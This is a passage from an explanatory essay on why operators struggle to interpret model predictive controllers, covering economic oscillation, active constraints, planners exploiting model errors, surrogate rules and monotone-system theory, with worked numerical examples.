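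Durand concludes that the oscillation is neither a loss of stability nor a malfunction, since the state stayed in the stability region and nothing in the optimisation problem discouraged oscillation. That is right about safety, but the movement could wear out the actuators. Displaying $V$, its two limits and the constraint currently in force would probably make the pattern easy to follow.

The same simulation also shows how hard it would be to notice a real change. After half an hour, Durand added a source of heat that the controller's model did not include. The state still stayed in the stability region, and profit was slightly higher with the outdated model than with a corrected one, 32.71 against 32.58. This was partly because the outdated model's errors let the state move further from the boundary, into more profitable conditions. Nobody could therefore have told from the profit that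 the model was wrong.

Switching to a simpler controller is not always safer, either. In another simulation by Durand, with stronger extra heating and different regions, the state left the stability region. With the EMPC still in charge, the state stayed within a larger region that still counted as safe. When Durand instead switched to the simple backup controller as soon as the state left the stability region, the state left the safe region too. The backup controller was still designed for the reactor without the extra heat. This is a single simulated case, but it shows that an operator who turns off an advanced controller out of distrust can lose safety as well as money.

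### Calculations too long to do in one's head

In the paper dryer, the operator can see both moistures, both steam pressures and the steam limit, but may still think the controller has overreacted. Forbes and colleagues say that some operators will immediately understand why the first section dries the sheet past its target, but many will not.

The invented numbers from earlier show what the operator would have to work out. The errors at the press and the reel are

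$$y_1 = 2 - u_1, \qquad y_2 = 3 - 0.5\,u_1 - u_2, \qquad u_2 \le 1.$$

With the second section at its limit, $u_2 = 1$, the controller chooses $u_1$ to minimise $(2-u_1)^2 + (2-0.5u_1)^2$. At $u_1 = 2$, where the separate loop stops, the press error is zero. The square of a very small error is negligible, so the first bit of extra steam costs almost nothing at the press. At the reel, where the error is still 1, it lowers the cost at a rate of 1 per unit of steam. The controller therefore adds steam until the rising cost at the press matches the falling cost at the reel:

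$$2(u_1 - 2) = 2 - 0.5\,u_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_1 = 2.4.$$

The same reasoning applies whatever the weights. Even if the designer made press errors ten times as important, the controller would still apply about 2.05 units and leave the press slightly too dry. When errors are squared, a controller will generally move an output slightly off target if this brings another closer to its target. An operator can learn this as a rule of thumb, but working out which outputs the controller will move, and how far, is feasible with two variables and not with 108. Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, likewise trace operators' difficulty to a mismatch between the controller's joint calculation and the intuition operators have from single loops.

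These calculations become harder to follow when the set of active constraints changes. When the dryer's second section reaches its limit, the operator's understanding of what the steam in the first section responds to becomes out of date, even though that steam does not change abruptly.

Dropping a variable from the controller can make its actions jump. Suppose the reel sensor goes offline for recalibration while the first section is receiving 2.4 units of steam. With no reel error to reduce, the controller stops over-drying the sheet at the press and cuts the steam to 2 units, although nothing has changed at the press. If the second section stays at its limit, the paper at the reel becomes wetter, and its error rises from 0.8 to 1. Forbes and colleagues observe that such unexpected moves may be correct or an undesired result of an unusual operating mode, and that they are more likely in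 a large controller. This move is correct for the problem that remains, but it makes the paper worse in a way the controller can no longer measure.

A second incident at Burnaby shows a change of active constraints. Over about 14 hours, the controller repeatedly lowered its target for the temperature at the outlet of the riser, the chamber where hot catalyst cracks the oil. It normally keeps this temperature at its upper limit. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, the plant was in an upset and needed a higher pressure difference across a valve that regulates the flow of catalyst. If that difference falls below a safety limit, oil vapour can flow backwards into the regenerator and may cause an explosion. The controller had three ways to raise it. The usual one, the pressure difference between the reactor and the regenerator, had reached its limit. The other two were the riser temperature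 and the feed rate, and the costs set by the designers made the riser temperature the next choice.

The controller was therefore protecting the plant, even though this kept a variable below the maximum where operators normally see it. To explain the action, an engineer had to know which limits were active, which inputs were still free and how heavily the controller penalised using each one. The controller's designers had ranked these options long before, and nobody could have worked out the ranking from the temperature trend alone.

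An outdated limit can produce the same kind of behaviour. Staff sometimes tighten a variable's limits because an instrument is faulty or local conditions are unusual. By the time conditions return to normal, which may take days or weeks, they may have forgotten to restore the limits. Elnawawi and colleagues explain that each such variable can use up one of the controller's free inputs and force it to rely on undesirable moves, such as a change in the feed rate. In their example with two inputs, one tightened limit reverses the direction in which the controller moves an input. The move is correct for the limits the controller was given, and the solver reports a multiplier for a forgotten limit just as it does for a real one, so only someone who knows why the limit was set can tell that the move is a mistake.

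### Operation that never settles

Operators also expect a plant to settle after a disturbance. In a single control loop, an oscillation that does not die away often means poor tuning or a sticking valve, but an economic controller may keep the plant moving because movement is profitable.

Varying the concentration in a reactor can yield more product than holding it steady. Suppose a product forms at a rate equal to the square of the reactant's concentration, and the feed allows an average concentration of 2. Holding the concentration at 2 gives a rate of 4. Spending half the time at 1 and half at 3 gives an average rate of $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$, which is 25% more. This invented example leaves out how the reactor moves between concentrations and how temperature affects the reaction. The controller has to account for both, so an operator who understands the principle still cannot check whether a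 particular swing is the right size.

An EMPC may cycle for good economic reasons, but an observer cannot assume from this that a given cycle is a good one. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) separates two questions: whether the best way to run a plant is a steady state, a repeating cycle or something more complicated, and whether the controller will bring the plant to that regime. Theorists understand both questions fairly well for steady states but much less completely for anything else. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) points out that the plant may fail to converge to the best cycle, and so earn less than it could, even when the system is linear and the cost convex, which is usually the easy case.

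An operator can compare the plant's average profit over several cycles with its profit at the best steady state. If the average stays lower, the model, the horizon or the equipment probably needs attention. An operator who fears a runaway reaction cannot wait several cycles, so it is more useful to check whether the plant is following the path the controller predicted. A planned swing should match the prediction closely, whereas a leak or a failed sensor usually causes a deviation.

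### Plans that are about equally good

In other cases, the operator wrongly expects a large change in the inputs to have an important reason. Many industrial MPC systems choose their steady-state targets with a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear. The best solution can always be found at a corner of the permitted region, and a small change in prices can move it to a distant corner.

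Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two boilers must together supply 10 units of steam and that either could supply all of it. Steam costs 1.00 per unit from the first boiler and 1.01 from the second, so the optimiser runs only the first. If the first boiler's cost rises to 1.02, the optimiser moves the whole load to the second. This saves 0.1 on a bill of 10.2, or about 1%. Anyone could follow the arithmetic, but few operators would consider the saving worth switching boilers for. If the costs keep crossing, the load moves back and forth between the boilers.

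Nikandrov (2007) recounts earlier findings that a linear programme can worsen control by sending the MPC layer set points that vary much more than the controlled variables. Elnawawi and colleagues treat targets that bounce between their limits as a warning sign, and list possible causes including a poor model, inputs with nearly identical effects, forgotten limits and faulty instruments. The operator's suspicion is often justified here, unlike in the case of the dryer's trade-off.

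Several steady states may also tie for the lowest cost. Suppose a tank's pump has to pass on whatever flows in, and the cost depends only on the pumping rate. Every level between the tank's limits is then an optimal steady state. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026), which studies costs that do not depend on the state, therefore replaces the single steady state of the usual stability analysis with a set of optimal ones. An operator might find the tank half full one day and nearly full the next. The difference has no economic explanation, because the level depends on where the tank started or on how the solver breaks ties.

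Nonlinear problems can also have several local optima, which are plans that no small change would improve. For example, a robot vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a path on one side cannot be gradually shifted to the other without crossing the obstacle. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that a solver improving its plan in small steps therefore usually stays on the side where it started. To save time, MPC solvers often start from the previous plan, which is called a warm start. The vehicle may then pass on the left because an earlier plan did, even if passing on the right would now score better on the objective.

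A controller can act differently on two occasions when the state, the forecast and the limits are all the same, because the solver started from a different point. An observer who looks for the cause in the surroundings won't find it. The resulting behaviour can also be a fault, even when the solver has found a valid local optimum. For example, standard MPC can get stuck when several obstacles constrain the same passage.

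Comparing the alternatives explicitly provides a reason for the choice. The system in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes* solves a separate problem for each combination of sides that it considers and picks the solution with the lowest objective value, so an engineer can say how much worse the other routes scored. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of obstacles. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) notes that $M$ obstacles can give $2^M$ kinds of route (1,024 for ten obstacles), even without counting routes that circle an obstacle. To plan in real time, its method examines only a limited number of them and may miss the best.

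The same doubt arises with chemical plants. In the reactor simulations described above, Durand started the solver from the steady-state inputs each time and did not check whether the solutions were globally optimal. The solutions were useful because they gave a higher profit than the steady state, but nobody can say whether some details of the reactor's movements served a purpose or came from the choice of starting point.

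### Plans that exploit errors in the model

The most troubling of the puzzling actions are those that score well because the optimiser's model is wrong. Some plans are predicted to perform well because they would, and others only because the model overestimates them. Searching for the plan with the best predicted performance favours both kinds.

Suppose a controller compares 100 ordinary plans, each with a true cost of 10, and 100 unusual plans, each with a true cost of 12. Its model predicts the cost of ordinary plans more accurately, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 2 for unusual plans. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest predicted cost will be about 9.75 among the ordinary plans and about 7 among the unusual ones. The controller will therefore almost always pick an unusual plan, with a predicted cost of about 7 but a true cost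 of 12. If it considered only two unusual plans, it would pick one of them only about a quarter of the time, so a more thorough search makes the result worse.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that a robot's plans can get worse as the planner optimises them further. They used learned models that predict how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions, and a planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those and repeats. In one task, the robot has to go through a door between two rooms. They tested 148 problems of this kind, executing the planner's current plan after every round of the search. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling throughout. By round 30, the planner was failing 52%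 of the problems it had solved in an earlier round.

Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Keeping the actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses on the door task from 52% to 37%, but made no difference on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. In the cube task, each action was ordinary on its own, but the model was wrong about their combination.

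These failures are hard to detect from the planner's own predictions. On problems that the planner had solved at least once, the predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance. An explanation based on the model's predictions would therefore be coherent but false, because it would show the robot reaching its goal. To check whether each plan was consistent with its own prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the robot's actions from successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%.

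*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a good enough model could avoid the problem altogether. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the long-run reward of a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, if the world behaves according to model $T$. Two models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

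If $T$ is the real world and $T'$ the controller's model, the model ranks the policy that is actually worse above the better one. The paper proves that this happens for essentially any two models that do not rank all policies identically, provided the set of policies is large enough. The result covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and shows only that some pair of policies is in the wrong order. The difference between them may be tiny, and the optimiser may never have to choose between them. The paper also gives a weaker guarantee that, over short horizons, the model cannot cause reversals larger than a chosen size.

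MPC is partly protected because it usually plans over a short horizon and replans from new measurements at each step. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests this is probably due to the short horizon and replanning. This result comes from one task with 30 test episodes. Replanning did not remove the problem in Tian and colleagues' cube task, where adding their check to a planner that replanned still raised success from 70% to 81%.

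The same thing can happen in a process plant with a simple linear model. Take two inputs with nearly the same effect, and suppose the model contains

$$y_1 = u_1 + u_2, \qquad y_2 = u_1 + 1.01\,u_2.$$

To raise $y_2$ by 0.1 without changing $y_1$, the controller must lower $u_1$ by 10 and raise $u_2$ by 10. If the true coefficient is 0.99 instead of 1.01, a difference of 2%, those moves lower $y_2$ by 0.1, and the controller should have moved both inputs in the opposite directions. This is why industrial controllers check for inputs with similar effects before they optimise. An operator would be right to object to two large, opposing moves for such a small change, even though the controller's calculation was correct.

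## Can interpretability be defined by recognisable patterns?

Under the pattern criterion, a controller's actions are interpretable if they form a pattern a person can recognise and continue. The criterion goes back to Durand's remark that people respond to the pattern they see in a plant's states and inputs, and that the formulation of the control problem produces this pattern. Since the model has to match the plant, a designer who wants a different pattern must change the objective or the constraints. The remark was about how satisfied people are with a controller, not whether they understand it. Durand illustrated it with constraints that smooth the inputs and with operator ratings invented for the example.

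Durand and Messina later listed pattern recognition as a possible basis for a definition but gave no formula, so the two definitions that follow are reconstructions.

### Two possible definitions

One definition compares a recorded trend with a small library of familiar shapes: a constant, a ramp, a repeating cycle, and switching between two limits. Let $z_0, \dots, z_{T-1}$ be the recorded values of one input or output, $R$ the width of its permitted range and $\mathcal{S}$ the library. The distance from the trend to the nearest familiar shape is

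$$D(z) = \min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \frac{1}{R} \sqrt{\frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (z_k - s_k)^2 }.$$

A heater with a range of 0 to 10 might run at 2, 2, 8, 8 and repeat this three times. The closest constant is 5, at a distance of 0.30 from the heater's trend. The closest ramp is at a distance of 0.29, switching between 0 and 10 is at 0.20, and a four-step cycle is at 0. The trend counts as a cycle because that pattern is the closest.

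The library of shapes needs restrictions, because a "cycle" as long as the recording fits any recording perfectly. Requiring at least three repetitions would prevent this. The choice of shapes also depends on the operator. Someone who runs a batch plant, where temperatures rise and fall on a schedule, is familiar with shapes that would alarm an operator whose plant runs steadily for months.

The other definition measures how well a short rule predicts the next action. Let $\pi(x)$ be the controller's action in state $x$, and let $r_L$ be the best rule of length at most $L$ that an analyst can find. Its average error over $M$ test states that the analyst did not use to find the rule is

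$$E(L) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left| \pi(x_m) - r_L(x_m) \right|.$$

A controller is interpretable in this sense if a rule short enough to remember can predict its actions with little error. A more direct test would be to have a person watch the trends and forecast the next action.

Defining interpretability by familiar shapes can give a different answer from defining it by short rules. For example, a sequence might start at 0.1 and compute each new value as $4x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the previous value. The next values are 0.36, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59, 0.97 and 0.11. This short rule predicts every step, but the sequence resembles no familiar shape. A plant may also hold steady for weeks, which is a familiar shape, while nobody knows how its controller would respond to a disturbance. The library of shapes describes what the plant has done, whereas a short rule also covers states the plant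 has not yet visited.

### When theory guarantees a pattern

A well-designed tracking controller brings the plant to its set point and keeps it there if the limits allow, so the long-run pattern is a constant. For an economic controller, the pattern depends on the plant and the cost. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* gives a condition that covers both steady states and cycles. It requires a number $c$ and a function $\lambda(x) \ge 0$ such that, for every permitted state and action,

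$$\lambda(f(x,u)) - \lambda(x) \le \ell(x,u) - c.$$

The function $\lambda$ acts like stored energy. When the inequality is added over $T$ steps, all the terms on the left cancel except the first and last, which together are at least $-\lambda(x_0)$. Dividing by $T$ then shows that the average cost cannot stay below $c$ in the long run. So if a steady state or cycle has an average cost of exactly $c$ per step, no other way of running the plant has a lower long-run average cost. A stricter inequality, with a margin that grows with the distance from the steady state or cycle, helps to prove that the controller brings the plant there.

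Linear models with convex limits and a strictly convex cost meet the strict condition for a steady state, provided the limits also meet a technical requirement, so an operator of such a plant can expect the trends to level off. There is no systematic way to check the condition for nonlinear plants in general, and *Convergent Economic Model Predictive Control through parameter-varying storage functions for dissipativity* (2022) notes that the check is much harder for cycles and irregular regimes than for steady states.

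Even when a cycle is the best way to run a plant, an ordinary MPC controller may never start it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine can idle at a cost of 1 per step. It can also spend one step starting up, again at a cost of 1, and then run a two-step cycle whose steps cost 0 and 1.2. The cycle costs 0.6 per step on average, so the machine should start. A controller with a horizon of three steps and no terminal cost compares two plans:

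$$\text{start now: } 1 + 0 + 1.2 = 2.2, \qquad \text{idle once, then start: } 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.$$

The controller idles for one step, makes the same comparison again, and so idles forever. This happens with every odd horizon of three or more. One remedy is to apply as many planned actions as the cycle has steps before solving the problem again. The controller would then carry out both the idle step and the start-up, and go on to run the cycle, but it would respond to new measurements only half as often.

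The idling machine would score perfectly on the first definition, because its trend is constant, and it would follow the shortest possible rule. An operator would have no reason to suspect that its cost per step is 0.4 higher than it should be.

### Turnpikes

Theory also describes the shape of a long plan. According to the turnpike property, the best plan over a long horizon stays near one state most of the time, usually the best steady state. The economist Paul Samuelson and his co-authors named the property after a fast road that is worth taking on a long journey, even if reaching and leaving it adds some distance. *Numerical solving of an optimal control problem in large time horizon* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft, which spends most of a flight near its cruising altitude.

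Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove the property for controllable linear systems with a quadratic cost and no limits. If the plan must lead from $x_0$ to $x_1$ in time $T$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{u}$ are the best steady state and its input, then for long enough horizons

$$\|x(t) - \bar{x}\| + \|u(t) - \bar{u}\| \le C \left( \|x_0 - \bar{x}\| + \|x_1 - \bar{x}\| \right) \left( e^{-\nu t} + e^{-\nu (T-t)} \right).$$

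The positive constants $C$ and $\nu$ do not depend on $T$. The last bracket is large only near the start and the end. With $\nu = 1$ and $T = 20$, it is about 1 at either end and 0.00009 halfway through.

The end of the plan can mislead someone who sees it on a screen. In an example from *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021), the best plan keeps an investor's capital near a fixed level for most of the horizon and then spends all of it. An MPC controller may make a similar plan, but it replans at every step, so it may never carry out the final part. A display of predicted values would help in the greenhouse, but it could also show a tank running empty at the end of every plan while the real tank stays half full.

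The familiar part of the plan is not always a steady state either. Trélat and Zuazua describe a system with only one best steady state, where the objective being minimised totals 52.4 over 100 time units for a plan that stays near that state and 45.7 for a plan that circles far away from it. They also explain how to construct systems whose best long plans spend most of their time in chaotic motion. A controller that followed such a plan would be optimal, but its trends would match no pattern in the library.

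Small differences can also decide which pattern appears, so an operator who had learned one pattern would have no warning of a switch to a different one. In another example, two steady states, at 0.059 and 1.961, are equally good. Plans that start below a critical value between 1.16 and 1.17 stay near the lower state in their middle part, and plans that start above it stay near the upper one. In a variant with a free end point, lengthening the horizon from 2.3 to 2.31 moved the plan from one steady state to another.

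### Exact rules and their length

A surrogate, which is a simpler rule or model fitted to imitate the controller, provides a measurement for the second definition. Its size gives $L$ and its error gives $E$.

Explicit MPC stores the control law as the table of regions described earlier. The table predicts every action exactly, so only its length matters. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) reports 13 regions for a motor controller with a horizon of two steps and 59 with three steps. Tables for longer horizons did not fit in the chip's memory. The two controllers performed almost equally well, so the designer could choose the shorter table. This choice is not available for larger systems. In *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019), which controls a chain of vehicles linked by springs and dampers, the number of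 regions exploded with a horizon of ten steps or with more than three vehicles.

The law is somewhat easier for a person to understand than the number of regions suggests. Several regions can share the same rule, as Karg and Lucia point out. The law is also continuous across the boundaries between regions, as *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) explains, so a rule remains nearly right just outside its own region. In the paper machine, suppose the sheet is 2 points too wet at the press. While the second dryer section has steam to spare, the first section receives 2 units regardless of the moisture at the reel. The second section reaches its limit when the sheet is also 2 points too wet at the reel. Someone who keeps using the same rule past that limit is wrong by 0.04 units when the sheet is 2.1 points too wet at the reel, and by 0.4 units when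 it is 3 points too wet there.

### Decision trees

Shortening a rule usually introduces some error. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) found that trees with more leaves, or end points, imitated general machine-learning models better.

Mitrai's tree imitates an MPC controller that sets the feed flow of a reactor to keep one concentration at 0.6. Mitrai solved the control problem at 50 concentrations between 0.1 and 0.9, then fitted a tree with four leaves. The tree splits the range at 0.48, 0.62 and 0.69, and each leaf has a formula built from a set of 19 functions. For comparison, Mitrai also fitted a tree of the same depth with linear leaves, and a single formula built from the same set of functions. Each surrogate then controlled the simulated reactor from a starting concentration of 0.75.

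| Surrogate | Average error in the predicted flow | Increase in tracking error compared with MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with formulas | 0.062 | 1.9% |
| Tree with linear leaves | 0.422 | 89% |
| Single formula | 1.273 | 32% |

The tree with linear leaves predicted the flow three times as accurately as the single formula but controlled the reactor much worse. $E$ averages the error over the whole range of concentrations, but the reactor spends most of its time near the set point, where even a small persistent error keeps it off target. This is only one simulated run, but it shows that a low $E$ does not guarantee that the surrogate will run the plant the way the controller does.

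A short formula is not always readable, either. At concentrations above 0.69 the controller always sets the flow to 75 litres per minute, but the tree's formula there is

$$71.983 + 1.088\,e^{x} - 0.407\,x^2 e^{x} + 0.421\,x e^{1/x}.$$

This comes to 75.00 at concentrations of both 0.7 and 0.9. The formula is effectively constant, but an engineer who read it literally would think that the flow depends on the concentration. Mitrai explains that the fitting problem had several equally good solutions and that the weights in its objective also influenced the result. A tree with constant leaves would have shown this part of the law more clearly, although its average error over the whole range was 1.87.

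### Imitating the whole plan

Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025), in *ExAMPC*, imitate the controller's entire plan rather than its next action. Their nonlinear MPC controller drives a simulated racing car and plans seven seconds ahead. Listing a planned signal every 20 milliseconds takes 350 numbers. They instead divide the seven seconds into three sections and describe the signal in each with five coefficients, for a total of 15 numbers. In each section, the first coefficient gives the signal's average level, the second mainly gives its rate of change, and the others add curvature and finer detail. Each plan is therefore built from a few levels and ramps plus corrections, which resembles the library of shapes.

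They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the coefficients from the car's current state. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each measurement contributed to each coefficient. The results make physical sense: the planned steering angle is larger at low speeds, and the throttle opens fastest when the car is slow or has just braked. But the training data came from one lap of one track. The contributions to steering are skewed to one side because most of the corners are left-handed, so the pattern reflects the track as well as the controller.

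The forest is too complicated to read, so Allamaa and colleagues use SHAP to explain it. The explanations therefore describe the imitation and not the original controller. They also tried readable formulas, but only to predict the controller's optimal cost and computing time. The formulas' mean squared error was about 18 times the forest's.

A second experiment, on automated parking, also shows that an average error can reveal little. One neural network was trained only to match the coefficients, and its plans broke a constraint in 8,113 of 57,632 test cases. Another was also penalised during training for breaking constraints, and its plans broke one in 556 cases, although it matched the coefficients slightly less well, with a mean squared error of 0.00020 against 0.00017. Choosing on accuracy alone would therefore favour the network that broke constraints about 15 times as often.

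### Fuzzy rules

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* uses IF-THEN rules to describe a controller. In one rule for a pendulum on a cart, the force is about −21,300 when the angle and angular velocity are both negative. Labels such as "negative" are fuzzy, so an angle can be partly "neutral" and partly "positive", and the prediction is a weighted average of the outputs of the rules that apply. Three labels for each of two variables give nine rules.

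The rules a user reads are simpler than the ones whose accuracy is reported. Each fitted rule ends in a linear formula, but XCF displays a single average force in its place. The pendulum's controller was itself a fuzzy controller, which probably made it easy for fuzzy rules to imitate.

A set of rules fitted near one state predicted the force there much better than a set for all states, with a typical error of 5 instead of 103. But when each set controlled the pendulum from that state, the local rules reproduced its angle no better than the global ones, probably because the pendulum moved away from the states the local rules were fitted to. Refining the local rules with data from all states and from the pendulum's actual motion then reduced the error in the angle to about a twentieth.

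The number of rules also grows quickly: with three labels per variable, five variables need 243 rules and 14 need about 4.8 million. For a wheeled robot whose controller uses 14 measurements, the researchers constructed five features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, because the raw measurements do not directly show a movement's purpose. This also keeps the list of rules much shorter. In four obstacle layouts, the fuzzy rules reproduced 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME's linear models. The rules do not explain whether the robot will turn left or right, because the measure of sharpness ignores direction. The robot's controller was a trained neural network. XCF needs only a controller's inputs and outputs, so it could be applied to MPC, but neither test used it that way.

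### Policies written as short programs

In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) search directly for readable rules, without using an optimising controller. A language model writes short Python programs, a simulator scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt for the model to improve. Each run tried about 10,000 programs, and successful runs took around ten hours on one graphics processor.

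One task was to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The best program amounts to

$$u = \begin{cases} -5\,\theta - 0.9\,\dot{\theta} & \text{if } |\theta| < 0.5, \\ \operatorname{sign}(\dot{\theta}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $u$ is cut off at −1 and 1. The motor pushes with the motion until the pendulum is nearly upright, then balances it. This is about as interpretable as a control law can be, and it also produces recognisable trends, with the input switching between its limits and then settling.

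Even so, it is easy to misread. Bosio and Mueller's own written version has $+5\,\theta$ in the first line, which by their equation of motion would push a leaning pendulum further over. The written version leaves out that the program reverses the sign of the angle when computing it.

Bosio and Mueller's program for catching a ball in a cup is longer and includes conditions that can never hold, because they refer to positions outside the cup's range. After reading the program and watching the simulation, they noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup. They added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is above it, and far fewer of 10,000 attempts failed. Few operators could repair an MPC controller so directly. But the method does not guarantee stability, and they did not test whether other people could understand the programs. Replacing an optimiser with a program also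 gives up the optimiser's explicit handling of constraints, a main reason process plants use MPC.

### Familiar patterns that hide a problem

A sensor stuck at one value produces a constant trend while the real temperature drifts, and a sticking valve can produce a cycle as regular as that of a profitable economic controller. The distance $D$ is small in all three cases, so it cannot meet the stricter standard of letting the operator tell when an action is bad.

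A genuine pattern can also end without warning. In the refinery incident described earlier, anyone watching could have recognised the steady rise in steam and extrapolated it correctly until the feed was cut. Nothing in the rise indicated the cut, which came from a constraint that had not yet affected the feed.

Surrogates have the same weakness when such cases are rare in the test data. Suppose a rule is wrong by 0.1 in 995 of 1,000 states and by 10 in the other five, where a safety limit is active. Its average error is 0.15, the same as for a rule that is wrong by 0.15 everywhere. The second rule is harmless, but the first could lead an operator to mistake a correct emergency action for a fault. Also reporting the largest error overall and the average error for each set of active constraints would distinguish the two rules. The analyst would still need test states in which the safety limit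 is active, and ordinary plant records may contain none.

Finally, someone may recognise a pattern correctly without knowing its cause. A building's heating might switch on at four every morning because electricity is cheap then or because the rooms must be warm by seven. The same short rule predicts the heating perfectly in both cases. If the cheap tariff moves to midnight, only a person who knows the reason can say whether the heating should still start at four. Inferring the controller's cost weights from its behaviour may not identify the reason, since different costs can produce the same behaviour.

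Information from inside the optimisation can help explain a controller's actions. Naagarajan and colleagues explain single MPC actions by combining the multipliers of active constraints with knowledge of the process and of how its variables influence one another over time. In tests on a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process, their explanations were 53% more accurate than those from LIME, which relies on a local surrogate model. Experts checked the results.

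## Can interpretability be defined by predictable directions?

Under the direction criterion, a controller's actions are interpretable if inputs and outputs move in directions a person can predict. Durand and Messina mentioned the idea only as "directionality in process behavior when the input trajectories take certain directions". The criterion fits how operators already think, since they expect more steam to make paper drier and expect the controller to add steam when the sheet is wetter. The first expectation is about the plant and the second is about the controller, so the criterion needs two definitions. Both definitions below are reconstructions.

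Raising a plant input $u_j$ should always move an output $y_i$ in the same direction, so $\partial y_i / \partial u_j$ has the same sign in all conditions. Likewise, a rise in a measurement $x_i$ should always move the controller's chosen action $u_j^*$ in the same direction, so $\partial u_j^* / \partial x_i$ keeps its sign.

The controller's behaviour and the plant's are easy to mix up when reading a trend. On a cold night, a building's records show high heating together with low room temperatures, because the controller responds to the cold. Someone who mistook this for the plant's response to heating would conclude that heating cools the rooms.

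Process engineers also use "directionality" to mean that a plant's response depends strongly on which combination of inputs changes. *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (Skogestad, Morari and Doyle, 1988) gives the example of a distillation column whose inputs are the reflux (liquid returned to the top) and the boil-up (vapour sent up from the bottom). Moving these inputs in opposite directions has up to 142 times the effect of raising them together.

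Each input changes the product compositions in a predictable direction when it moves alone. In the model's units, one unit of reflux raises the light component by 0.878 in the top product and 1.082 in the bottom product, and one unit of boil-up lowers it by 0.864 and 1.096. To make both products purer, a controller can raise both inputs by one unit, which should add 0.014 at the top and remove 0.014 at the bottom. But the reflux might actually rise by 1.2 units and the boil-up by 0.8, errors that Skogestad and colleagues consider reasonable for process control. The light component would then rise by 0.36 at the top and 0.42 at the bottom, making the bottom product less pure, which an operator would not have foreseen from the signs of the four effects.

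### Plants that always respond the same way

Mathematicians have a well-developed theory of plants with predictable directions, which they call monotone systems. Angeli and Sontag, in *Monotone Control Systems*, extended it to systems with inputs and outputs. Imagine two copies of a plant. One starts at least as high as the other in every state and receives at least as much of every input at every moment. The plant is monotone if that copy then stays at least as high in every state for all time:

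$$x_1 \ge x_2, \quad u_1(t) \ge u_2(t) \;\; \text{for all } t \quad \Longrightarrow \quad x(t; x_1, u_1) \ge x(t; x_2, u_2) \;\; \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

An engineer can check this without solving the equations. If the states change at the rates $f(x,u)$, it is enough under mild conditions that

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j} \ge 0 \;\; (i \ne j) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial u_j} \ge 0$$

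everywhere. A heated room passes the test. The heater warms the air, warm air warms the walls, and warm walls warm the air, so more heating never makes any part of the room cooler at any time. The theory also covers plants in which some variables move down when others move up, as long as one consistent labelling of "up" and "down" fits all the interactions.

*Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) explains that if a monotone plant starts at rest and an input only increases, the output cannot reverse direction. In a slightly stricter class of monotone systems, a plant with constant inputs has no stable cycles. A lasting oscillation in such a plant must therefore come from a changing input, so an engineer can look for the cause in the controller or an outside disturbance.

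According to *A necessary condition for non-monotonic dose response* (2024), an output responds monotonically to an input if every route by which the input influences that output has the same overall sign. An operator who cares about one output therefore does not need the whole plant to be monotone.

Yu and Sontag (2026), in *On non-monotonic steady state response curves*, show that the final response of a stable plant can reverse direction as the input grows only if the plant has either two routes from input to output with opposite effects, or a self-reinforcing loop and a self-correcting loop in suitable places. The theorem assumes that each interaction keeps its sign. An engineer who finds neither structure in a diagram of the plant can rule out a reversal without knowing any of the rates. Finding one shows only that a reversal is possible.

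### Outputs that first move the wrong way

In an inverse response, the output first moves in the opposite direction to its eventual change. King's *Practical Process Control Part 11* gives the example of a boiler drum, which contains water full of steam bubbles. Adding feed water eventually raises the level, but the new water is slightly cooler, so at first less of the contents turns to steam, the bubbles take up less space and the level falls.

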